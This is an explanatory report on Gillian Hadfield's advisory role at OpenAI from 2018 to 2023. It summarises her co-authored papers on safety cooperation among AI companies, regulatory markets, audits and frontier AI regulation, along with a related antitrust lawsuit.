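# Gillian Hadfield as Policy Advisor to OpenAI, 2018–2023

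## What public documents show about the role

Gillian K. Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist who studies how societies make and enforce rules, and how governments might regulate artificial intelligence (AI). By her own account, she was a senior policy advisor to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2018 to 2023. She was also a professor at the University of Toronto during those years.

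In her June 2026 CV, Hadfield (2026) lists a law degree and an economics doctorate from Stanford, with a doctoral thesis on the design of long-term contracts. She taught at the University of Southern California from 2001 to 2018. At the University of Toronto, she was professor of law and of strategic management until 2024, and from 2019 to 2023 she directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a university research centre. She now holds a chair in AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Her 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*, argues that present legal rules are too slow, costly and local for a complex global economy. It also introduced the regulatory market, an idea she later developed with an OpenAI colleague. In a regulatory market, government sets required outcomes, licenses competing private regulators, and makes companies buy oversight from them.

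OpenAI had a small policy team in 2018 and 2019. Three of its members, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell, wrote papers with Hadfield in 2019. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Brundage went on to lead OpenAI's Policy Research and AGI Readiness teams, according to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any cognitive task a person can.)

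Much of Hadfield's writing from this period relates to how far AI companies can govern themselves. Self-regulation means that a company or industry writes and enforces its own rules without formal public oversight, as when an industry association writes a testing standard and expels members who ignore it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep, such as a pledge to let outsiders test a system before release.

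Companies that regulate themselves still face political pressure. Clark and Hadfield (2020) point out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that many self-regulatory efforts aim to ward off government regulation. But these efforts lack political accountability because no public body formally oversees them. Voluntary rules can also become binding if companies write them into contracts. Clark and Hadfield recount that after the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh, European clothing retailers set up a factory safety accord that, unlike an ordinary voluntary commitment, third-party arbitrators could enforce.

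When Hadfield began advising OpenAI, most discussion of AI governance centred on "soft law", meaning principles, codes and standards that governments cannot directly enforce. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) cites a count of 634 soft law programmes as of 2019, about 95% of them dating from 2015 or later. Google was still arguing in 2019 that self-regulation and co-regulation had largely worked. Legislation had barely started. Hadfield and Clark describe a provision on automated decisions in the European Union's 2018 data protection law as arguably the first AI legislation anywhere.

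### Biographies and CVs

Hadfield's website biography, *Bio*, lists her as Senior Policy Advisor from 2018 to 2023. Her April 2024 CV (Hadfield, 2024) gives the same title and dates, as does Hadfield (2026), from February 2026. The Toronto law faculty's page, University of Toronto's *Prof. Gillian Hadfield*, gives the same years.

Johns Hopkins University's faculty page, *Gillian K. Hadfield*, gives a different start year, dating the role from 2019 to 2023. The title and final year are the same in every source that gives dates, so only the start year is in dispute. Hadfield is best placed to know it, and she has given the same year since at least April 2024. Toronto's agreement with her adds only limited support, since universities often take such biographies from the professor.

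Hadfield's list of talks includes one at OpenAI in March 2018 on AI alignment and human normativity, the practice of classifying conduct as acceptable or unacceptable and enforcing those judgements. She gave the same talk that year at Google DeepMind, the Vector Institute and a Berkeley research centre, so it is evidence of contact with OpenAI but not of an appointment. On balance, the evidence favours 2018 as the year she was appointed, though an appointment letter or a biography from that year would be needed to settle the question.

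Several organisations still describe the role as current, which is wrong if Hadfield's own dates are right. Most of these pages show signs of being out of date. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, lists Johns Hopkins as her institution at the top of its profile, *Gillian Hadfield*, but then describes her as director of the Toronto institute and advisor to OpenAI, two posts that by her account ended in 2023. The funder's *Fellows Community* page puts the OpenAI role in the past. Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme where she was an economist, has only partly updated its own profile, *Gillian Hadfield*, which gives 2023 as the end of the institute directorship but describes the OpenAI role in the present tense.

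The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, has two versions of Hadfield's profile online. The newer one, Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield*, describes her as a "former" advisor to OpenAI, while the older one lists the role as current. A University of Toronto research directory entry, *Gillian Hadfield*, also lists the role as current, which contradicts the university's own law faculty. The pages that list the role as current probably were not updated, though readers could take them to mean that Hadfield still works with OpenAI.

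In a biography published for a 2021 conference, Stanford Law School listed Hadfield's OpenAI role alongside her Toronto posts. This shows that the role was public while she held it, and it is stronger evidence than a later recollection because it was written at the time.

### Affiliations on papers

Author lines are useful here because they are dated and the authors supply them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, July 2019), a paper on competition between AI companies, lists OpenAI as each author's only affiliation and gives an openai.com contact address for Hadfield. She was by then a professor at the University of Toronto, but the author line omits the university.

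An email address on the company's domain suggests that OpenAI had given her an account, which is stronger evidence of a working relationship than a line in a biography. Most readers of the paper would have assumed she was a member of staff, like Askell and Brundage. The author line does not show whether she was an employee or a consultant.

Hadfield's affiliations appeared in a different order five months later, when she and Clark released *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* as a preprint in December 2019. The preprint gives an OpenAI address for Clark and a Toronto one for Hadfield. A footnote lists her affiliations as the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the Vector Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and, last, OpenAI. The version for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference also lists OpenAI last. The change of order since July does not necessarily mean that her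 job had changed, because authors choose which affiliations to list and in what order, and may choose differently for different papers.

The April 2023 version of *Regulatory Markets* lists Hadfield's affiliations as the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and OpenAI. Clark had moved to Anthropic by then. If Hadfield's listing was up to date, her OpenAI role ended between April and December 2023. The journal version (Hadfield and Clark 2026) lists her affiliations as Johns Hopkins and Vector. This is consistent with the role having ended, but it cannot date her departure because authors normally list their current institutions. The 2026 author notes do not mention that both authors once held posts at OpenAI.

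An affiliation on a paper shows that the author had a tie to the institution when the paper appeared. It is no evidence that the author influenced the institution's decisions, and it does not show whether the institution commissioned the paper, agreed with it or originated its ideas. Hadfield lists a talk on "competitive approved private regulators" at the University of Chicago in October 2016, before either date given for the start of her OpenAI role, so OpenAI's name on the regulatory markets paper does not mean the proposal originated there.

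Hadfield lists a 2022 research agenda on the economic effects of code-generating models, written with Pamela Mishkin, Sam Manning, Tyna Eloundou and Emily Eisner, and names OpenAI as the publisher. The company's part is clearer in this one case because it chose to publish the work, but publication does not show what Hadfield contributed or whether OpenAI acted on the paper.

### Duties, pay and departure

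These biographies and CVs contain almost nothing about the job beyond its title and years. Neither they nor the author notes on the papers describe Hadfield's duties, hours or pay, the decisions she had access to, whom she reported to or why she left. None of these documents includes a statement by OpenAI on her appointment or departure.

Both 2026 versions of Hadfield's CV list OpenAI under "Other positions held", a heading that is a poor guide to how much work a post involved. The list is separate from her university posts and includes advisory boards and conference committees, but also a year as law clerk to a federal appeals judge and a consultancy for the World Bank. Between February and June 2026, she moved her advisory post at Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, from that list to "Present positions" without changing its title or dates. She marks her current research post at Google as part-time,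 but the OpenAI entry has no such note.

While advising OpenAI, Hadfield ran the Schwartz Reisman Institute and taught courses on contract law, responsible AI and AI governance. From 2021 to 2023 she also sat on the Canadian government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, so for about two years she was advising a government and an AI company at the same time. She lists both roles on her CV, which does not show how she divided her time or what arrangements the council or OpenAI made about the overlap.

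Hadfield gives the amounts of many research grants, including $675,000 from Meta for 2022–2023, and lists none from OpenAI. Her list is a selection of grants, fellowships and awards. It would not normally include a salary or consulting fee, so it does not show whether OpenAI paid her.

The list of talks is again the closest thing to evidence of what Hadfield did inside the company. She spoke at OpenAI in August 2019 on why the science of AI needs a science of normativity, in November 2019 on modelling norms among multiple agents, and in December 2021 on regulating AI. The list doesn't show who attended or whether anyone did anything differently afterwards.

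Interviews are the most likely place to find a fuller account. Hadfield has given dozens, so she may have described the work in one even though her CVs give little detail. Published introductions do not always mention the role, even when it is relevant. The notes to Hear This Idea's September 2021 podcast interview, *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, introduce her only by her Toronto posts, although she was advising OpenAI at the time and the conversation covered AI regulation. In the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's 2025 podcast *Private Governance*, the host traced her work with Clark to 2019 and identified Clark as a co-founder of Anthropic.

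Hadfield also lists a Radio-Canada interview about OpenAI from November 2023, the month the company's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Her CV gives only the year her advisory role ended, so it does not show whether she was still an advisor at the time of the interview.

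## Papers with OpenAI staff on cooperation and oversight

In a July 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues, including Hadfield, argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, even if they would all prefer to spend more. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarises the paper for general readers. Askell, Brundage and Clark signed the summary, but Hadfield did not.

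The paper defines responsible development as keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate, with evidence they would accept. To do this, a company may have to test more, delay a release or abandon a project, and in each case it loses time or money.

### Why companies may spend too little on safety

In most industries, customers, liability law and regulation give companies outside reasons to make safe products. Askell and her co-authors thought all three were weaker for AI.

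Customers reward safety only if they can recognise it. Most buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex machine learning model, just as they cannot judge that of aviation software. Waiting to see which systems fail is dangerous if some failures are irreversible. Developers can also misjudge their own systems, and an overconfident company may skip precautions unintentionally.

Liability law makes companies pay for the harm they cause, but AI can harm people in ways that are hard to trace to one company, such as by reducing trust in online sources. A catastrophe could also cost more than a company or its insurer could pay, so the company has less financial reason to guard against the largest losses. Many of the people harmed would not be customers. A biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, for example, is more likely to hurt the defendants than its buyer.

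Regulation could fill some of these gaps, but in 2019 little of it was aimed at AI. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies could move to another country to avoid strict rules. Slow regulation is also poorly suited to systems that act faster than people can, such as the automated trading that has caused "flash crashes" in financial markets.

A race makes these problems worse. If coming first is worth much more than coming second, a company can gain by cutting safety work to save time, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Once they all have, each is in roughly the same position as before, but with a riskier product. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. A price war is also a collective action problem, but it helps buyers while hurting sellers, whereas a race to cut safety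 work can hurt both.

Drug companies also profit from being early, but they have not abandoned safety testing. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers together set a minimum standard in established industries. They are therefore concerned about competition without such a minimum, not competition in general. They also concede that being first may not matter much in AI, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and often do better. They analyse the more pessimistic case, in which the leader has at least a moderate advantage.

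### The payoff model

The paper uses a simple game to show when a company would cooperate. There are two companies, and each either cooperates, by keeping its safety work at an acceptable level, or defects, by letting it fall below that level. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else. A company cooperates if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the probability, in its view, that the rival will cooperate, and the other letters are its payoffs:

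- a: both companies cooperate
- b: it cooperates and the rival defects
- c: it defects and the rival cooperates
- d: both companies defect

The left side is what the company expects from cooperating, and the right side is what it expects from defecting. (One footnote in the paper swaps b and c when it restates the conditions. The inequality above matches the paper's payoff table.)

Suppose that a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1 (illustrative numbers, not the paper's). Cooperating is worth 3p, and defecting is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Defecting is always better by 1, so the company defects even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate. If both companies reason this way, each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known collective action problem in game theory.

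If a fine for unsafe releases reduces c from 4 to 2, defecting is worth p + 1 and cooperating is still worth 3p, so cooperating is better when p is above 1/2. Trust can now change the outcome, which it could not before. If a company that cooperates alone also loses less, so that b rises from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to one letter in the inequality. The table illustrates each factor with an example from OpenAI's summary. Every example except the one in the "low advantage" row starts from a = 3, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1.

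| Factor | Change | Effect in the example | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Cooperation pays once p passes 1/2 | Companies disclose what they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | a rises | Raising a to 4 lowers the threshold to 1/3 | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to discuss their work |
| Low exposure | b rises | Raising b to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 1/3 | Electronics makers must use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so a rival that refuses does them little harm |
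| Low advantage | c falls | Lowering c from 4 to 2 makes cooperation possible, with a threshold of 1/2 | A USB connector that departs from the standard will not fit most devices |
| Shared downside | d falls | Lowering d to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 1/3 | The Three Mile Island accident led nuclear operators to set up a joint safety body |

The solder example involves a law, so it supports regulation at least as much as voluntary cooperation.

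Hadfield and her co-authors acknowledge that their model is simplified in several ways. Real companies can cooperate to varying degrees, and they may neglect safety through lack of foresight instead of by choice. The model also assumes that each company fully understands what the other is doing, though in practice a company may not know whether its rival has kept its word. Two other assumptions probably make the model too pessimistic. The first is that the companies interact only once, although repeated dealings usually help cooperation because each side can retaliate later. The second is that companies care only about profit. Hadfield and her co-authors do not believe this of real companies, and they warn that it could become self-fulfilling if people assume it.

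The paper does not estimate any of the payoffs for real AI companies. It describes what would have to change for companies to benefit from cooperating, but does not establish whether they are in such a race or how severe it would be.

### Strategies and the evidence on self-regulation

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies. The first is to promote accurate beliefs about the risks and about how much companies' interests overlap, since a company that wrongly thinks its rivals do not care about safety has less reason to cooperate. The second is joint research on shared problems, such as how to prove that a system behaves as intended or how to counter the misuse of synthetic media.

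The third strategy is to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny, for example by explaining release decisions or paying outsiders to find flaws. The authors do not favour full openness, which could expose private data or make dangerous systems easier to misuse. The fourth is to reward high safety standards and penalise low ones. Rewards could include early access to the newest computing hardware.

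OpenAI had taken some steps of this kind before the paper came out, so they are not evidence that it followed the paper's advice. In 2018 it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It had also begun releasing its GPT-2 language model in stages because of safety concerns.

The paper's evidence on self-regulation comes mainly from two American industries. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice among them. The chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Drawing on earlier research, Askell and colleagues report that INPO is generally considered the more successful of the two. They suggest this may be because INPO, unlike Responsible Care, has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory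 Commission, a government body that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

This explanation is plausible, but two programmes are too few to confirm it. The industries also differ in other ways. For example, an accident at one nuclear plant can damage public trust in every plant, which gives operators an unusually strong reason to watch each other. If the explanation is right, AI companies would struggle to regulate themselves well without a government regulator behind them.

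### Making companies' claims checkable

Trust is hard to build if companies cannot check what their rivals are doing. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to make developers' claims verifiable, meaning precise enough for outsiders to test against evidence. For example, outsiders can test a promise to follow a stated data protocol much more easily than a promise to act in society's interests.

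The report makes ten recommendations on institutions, software and hardware. They include keeping records detailed enough to trace the cause of an accident and running "red team" exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Another is that one developer measure exactly how much computing power a single project uses and report whether others could do the same.

Independent auditing matters most for the problem in the 2019 paper. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information private, but secrecy also lets them avoid scrutiny. An outside auditor could see confidential material and report whether a company's claims were true. In the payoff model, audits could raise p by showing that a rival is keeping its word, and lower c by making it harder to cut corners unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues recommended a task force to study who would pay for audits. They mentioned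 regulatory markets as a possible source of funding, and said that private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it.

Hadfield is sixth of the 59 authors and is listed with affiliations at OpenAI, the University of Toronto and its Schwartz Reisman Institute. The first five authors contributed equally, and the rest appear roughly in order of contribution, so she probably did more than most. Contributions could be writing, research or review, and the report does not identify which parts were hers. It includes a disclaimer that, except for the lead authors, authorship does not imply agreement with everything in it.

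### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law, which protects competition, limits how far rival companies can cooperate. Askell and colleagues mention this only briefly, as a condition on joint research, but the 2020 report has an appendix on it. US courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or output, and weigh the effects of others case by case. Brundage and colleagues warn that courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for anticompetitive conduct. In the leading case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition between engineers was unsafe and could therefore be restricted.

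A current lawsuit raises the same issue for AI. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the complaint relies on such public statements. The plaintiffs still have to show that these statements amount to an illegal agreement.

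The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement by senior employees of several AI companies, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This is close to the problem the 2019 paper set out. But Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. In the payoff model, a company that slows down while its rival carries on receives b, which is the outcome that makes cooperation risky. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies could slow down alone but could not agree to do it together.

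A joint slowdown is also harder to defend than much of what Hadfield and her co-authors proposed in 2019. Companies that share safety research can still compete to build better products. An agreement to slow down directly restricts that competition, and Brundage and colleagues list slower progress among the possible harms of collaboration.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

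Guidance from regulators may be more realistic. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many saw value in guidance on what companies may do. One thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent regulators from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. The two federal antitrust agencies are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The 2019 paper cites the existing guidelines, which date from 2000.

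### Standards, reporting and compliance

Government rules avoid part of this problem, because companies do not have to agree among themselves to slow down or meet a standard. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) argued that governments would have to intervene in "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Such models may develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, are hard to protect against misuse, and can spread quickly. For example, users posted Meta's LLaMA online within a week of its limited release to researchers in February 2023.

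The paper proposes three building blocks for regulation. Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Developers would report to regulators, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. Governments would enforce the standards through fines or, for the riskiest activities, by requiring a licence. The first standards would include risk assessments and outside scrutiny before release, and monitoring afterwards.

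In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation an important first step, since it can build expertise that regulators later use, but think it is unlikely to be enough. This position is firmer than that of the 2019 paper, which focused on what companies could do themselves. The difference does not show that Hadfield had changed her mind, because the 2023 paper has 24 authors and states that they do not necessarily endorse every claim.

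Hadfield's affiliations on the paper are the University of Toronto, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the Vector Institute and OpenAI. If the list was up to date, she was still an advisor in July 2023, three months later than the April paper shows. Apart from the six main authors, the other 18, including Hadfield, are listed alphabetically, so her contribution is even harder to identify than in the 2020 report.

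## The regulatory markets proposal with Jack Clark

The papers on cooperation mostly left open who should carry out and pay for outside checks on AI companies, if such checks are needed. Hadfield and Clark proposed a regulatory market as the answer.

Hadfield set out the idea in chapter 10 of her 2017 book, and she and Clark applied it to AI in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. In April 2023, they rebuilt the argument around two weaknesses in existing policy. Governments lack the technical knowledge to turn broad principles into detailed requirements for AI systems, and the industry bodies they rely on for standards are not accountable to voters. The mechanism has hardly changed since 2019, and the 2026 article in the law journal *Jurimetrics* keeps the 2023 argument but replaces the original example, commercial drones, with the testing of frontier models.

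### How the market would work

Under outcomes-based regulation, government begins by setting the outcomes companies must reach and leaves open how they reach them. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.

Private regulators, which are independent for-profit or non-profit organisations, then apply for licences. To get one, a regulator has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes. Government licenses several regulators in each field and requires every target, meaning each company or other organisation it wants to regulate, to buy oversight from one of them. A target can choose its regulator and switch to another.

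Private regulators would have powers such as imposing requirements and collecting fines. Clark and Hadfield suggest that a regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot behaviour that makes accidents more likely. The government would audit the results. If cars under one regulator crashed too often, the government could suspend, restrict or revoke that regulator's licence.

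Regulators would compete on cost and method, but not on how far they achieve the public's goals. If they could offer weaker oversight, companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. The licence should prevent this, because a regulator must achieve the required outcomes to keep it. A regulator could still win customers with a cheaper test that catches the same faults. Clark and Hadfield hope that the prospect of profit will attract engineers and investors to regulation, which governments have struggled to do with public budgets.

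This only works if government can measure the outcomes. If it cannot tell a thorough regulator from a lenient one, both will keep their licences, and companies will again have a reason to prefer the lenient one.

The same regulator could hold licences in several countries. Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with facial recognition, which governments might want to work equally well for different demographic groups. In their example, some regulators audit the training data, others run statistical tests on the results, and one asks jury-like panels to judge test cases. Canada accepts all three methods, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the data audits. A company picks a regulator accepted in the markets it wants to enter, and each country keeps its own standards.

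### From drones to frontier models

The detailed example in the 2019 paper is protecting commercial drones from adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model. In a well-known demonstration, a tiny change to a picture of a panda led a model to label it a gibbon with near certainty. A similar attack on a drone could make it misread its surroundings.

An aviation agency or a city would first set the outcome, such as a limit on how often attacks succeed against drones in use. Companies that make drones, fly them or supply their software would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulator might help them train their models to resist altered inputs, then test the models against attacks it had kept secret. Such training is expensive and can make a drone perform worse. A regulator could win customers by finding a cheaper method, or one that reduced performance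 less, while still meeting the limit.

Government would also have to keep the market competitive. Clark and Hadfield suggest capping each regulator's market share and requiring a regulator to give a departing customer's test sets and results to the customer's new regulator. This would make switching easier, but regulators would have less reason to invest in good tests if they had to share them with rivals. Clark and Hadfield also suggest rewarding regulators that raise standards, for example with temporary exclusive access to part of the market. Regulators could then compete to exceed the required outcomes, but not to fall below them.

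Outcomes are harder to measure in the 2026 example. Hadfield and Clark propose that licensed companies "red team" frontier models to find out whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Government could count successful attacks on drones, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to find out which regulators are good. An expert group would instead judge whether a regulator's work justified "high confidence" that a model was not vulnerable, and would develop more specific criteria over time. Hadfield and Clark call this a focus on outcomes, but in practice the experts would mostly be judging methods, which makes it harder to tell whether a regulator has lowered its standards.

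### Four existing schemes

Clark and Hadfield compare their proposal with four schemes in which private bodies already do regulatory work. They treat credit rating agencies and Boeing as warnings, and medical device audits and English legal services as more promising.

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers they rated. US regulators had meanwhile written ratings into financial rules, so many borrowers needed a good rating to sell their bonds. Government did little to check the agencies' work. A 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more power over them but barred it from regulating how they reached their ratings. In the 2008 crisis, the agencies very quickly downgraded whole classes of securities from AAA, the top rating, to junk.

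Clark and Hadfield conclude that government needs the budget and independence to oversee private regulators, and must protect competition between them. There were ten approved credit rating agencies when they wrote, but Moody's and S&P dominated the market. Government must also be able to carry out its threats, but so many rules relied on the ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval was hardly credible. Clark and Hadfield also cite evidence that S&P, after errors damaged its reputation, recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors, which is the kind of competition that licences are supposed to prevent.

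Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its safety oversight to manufacturers, including Boeing. Until 2004, the people who did this work were on the manufacturer's payroll but reported directly to the FAA. Under the later system, the manufacturer managed them. Government investigators had warned for years that supervision was weak. In fiscal year 2014, one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people and reviewed the work of only 9. Clark and Hadfield argue that independent regulators should do this work and that oversight needs stable funding. Fees from targets would pay for the private regulators, but the government would still need money to audit them.

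The Medical Device Single Audit Program is closer to a regulatory market. An international task force had tried for 18 years to get countries to adopt uniform rules for medical devices, and failed. Under the programme, a manufacturer can hire one private auditor, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept that auditor's report. Officials also audit the auditors. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that manufacturers wanted a single audit, but it does not show whether devices became safer, and Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge the results. Some of the standards could also be highly prescriptive, so the programme was not a full test of outcomes-based regulation.

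In England and Wales, a 2007 law created the Legal Services Board, which approves and supervises the bodies that regulate lawyers. New kinds of legal business gained about a third of the market within three to six years, but the regulators changed little. The nine approved regulators had little competition between them. Most regulated a single profession, such as solicitors or barristers, and the training needed to change profession made it very hard for a lawyer to switch regulators.

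None of the four schemes combined clear outcomes, real competition and strong public oversight, so they cannot show whether a regulatory market would work. They are more useful as evidence of how one could fail. The 2026 article discusses only the credit rating agencies and Boeing, as warnings about weak oversight.

### Possible roles for AI companies and their staff

Much of the expertise that private regulators would need was inside AI companies. Clark and Hadfield therefore suggested that their colleagues on OpenAI's safety and policy team could become a start-up. It would turn the team's research into regulatory tools, prove to governments that the tools worked, and sell them to AI companies. The paper does not indicate that OpenAI planned to do this.

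The suggestion is in tension with the proposal's emphasis on independence. Clark and Hadfield insist that regulated companies must not control their private regulators, even informally. They also list overlapping professional networks as a cause of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. Former OpenAI staff would know what to look for, but they would be regulating their old colleagues.

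Some former OpenAI staff have since moved into outside oversight. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center. Hadfield and Clark note that the founders of both, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Brundage, Hadfield's co-author on the cooperation paper, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its funders include philanthropic groups, an insurance company and employees of AI companies, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports. These examples support the prediction that expertise would move out of AI companies, but neither METR nor AVERI began as a business selling oversight that the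 law required companies to buy.

Clark and Hadfield also describe how a regulatory market could begin without legislation. For example, companies that build and use drones might form a consortium to stand in for a government agency. The consortium would set criteria and authorise regulators, which could include its members' own internal units if those units followed rules on independence. Once the scheme was shown to work, a public agency would take over.

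A consortium could probably start sooner than a government scheme, but until the handover it would be a form of self-regulation. Internal units would also have some of the conflicts of interest that Clark and Hadfield criticise at Boeing. They suggest that the consortium prepare a transition plan, but they set no deadline, so its members could delay the handover.

### A model of regulators' incentives

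Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used game theory to study how government should pay private regulators. In their model, each regulator chooses to be high-quality, which is expensive, or low-quality, which costs nothing extra but detects no unsafe behaviour. AI companies see this choice before deciding whether to work safely. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster, and if a regulator catches the company, it has to slow down. The model has 50 regulators and 50 companies, which tend to copy their more successful peers.

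Bova and colleagues compare two ways for government to pay regulators. A "bounty" goes to a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but government takes it back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. The table shows what a regulator earns under the paper's main settings: high quality costs 1, a high-quality regulator has a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, and the government payment is 1.2.

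| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the reason for the main result. With bounties, a high-quality regulator deters unsafe behaviour, so it has nobody to catch and loses 1. Regulators then stop investing, and companies return to unsafe behaviour. With vigilant payments, the high-quality regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 and ends up 0.2 ahead, while the low-quality regulator loses its payment for missing unsafe behaviour. If low-quality regulators detect nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of high quality.

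Vigilant payments do not completely solve the problem. If companies are always safe, a low-quality regulator earns more than a high-quality one (1.2 compared with 0.2). Regulators may then become complacent, which allows unsafe behaviour to return.

Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that had the same detection rate. The government regulator was better at deterring unsafe behaviour, but it slowed companies down when the risks were low enough that society would have preferred faster progress. Private regulators slowed companies less in these cases because they stopped investing when they could not deter them. The comparison partly depends on assuming that the government regulator always checks equally hard, whereas a real one could adjust.

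The results also depend on whose losses from a disaster the model includes. In one illustration, large language models have about a 50% risk of disaster, and skipping safety work makes development four times faster. The basic model includes only the loss to the company responsible, so it implies that a regulatory market would mostly over-regulate in this case. When Bova and colleagues added harm to the rest of society, the market became much more worthwhile.

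The model is good evidence that the wrong payments could undermine a regulatory market, but weaker evidence that the right ones would make it succeed. Vigilant payments require government to discover what regulators have missed, which the FAA often failed to do. The model also assigns companies to regulators instead of letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues expect that companies in a real market would probably pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably.

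### Should developers choose their own referees?

The same concern is central to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished in 2026. The essay discusses independent verification organisations (IVOs), a later idea related to private regulators. IVOs are private bodies that a government licenses to check whether AI developers meet set safety outcomes. Under most current proposals, developers would choose and pay their IVO, giving it a financial reason to be lenient.

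AI Frontiers recommends mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a risk could lose its own money. Insurers may also have more reason than individual companies to encourage precautions. LawAI compares this to fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains from all of that protection.

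Insurance has similar weaknesses. Developers would probably choose and pay their insurers too, and a catastrophe could cost more than an insurer could pay, as Hadfield and her co-authors pointed out in 2019. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that insurers cannot tell which models their customers use or whether the customers' claimed safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such controls. Insurers might therefore need independent inspectors, so insurance and IVOs could work together.

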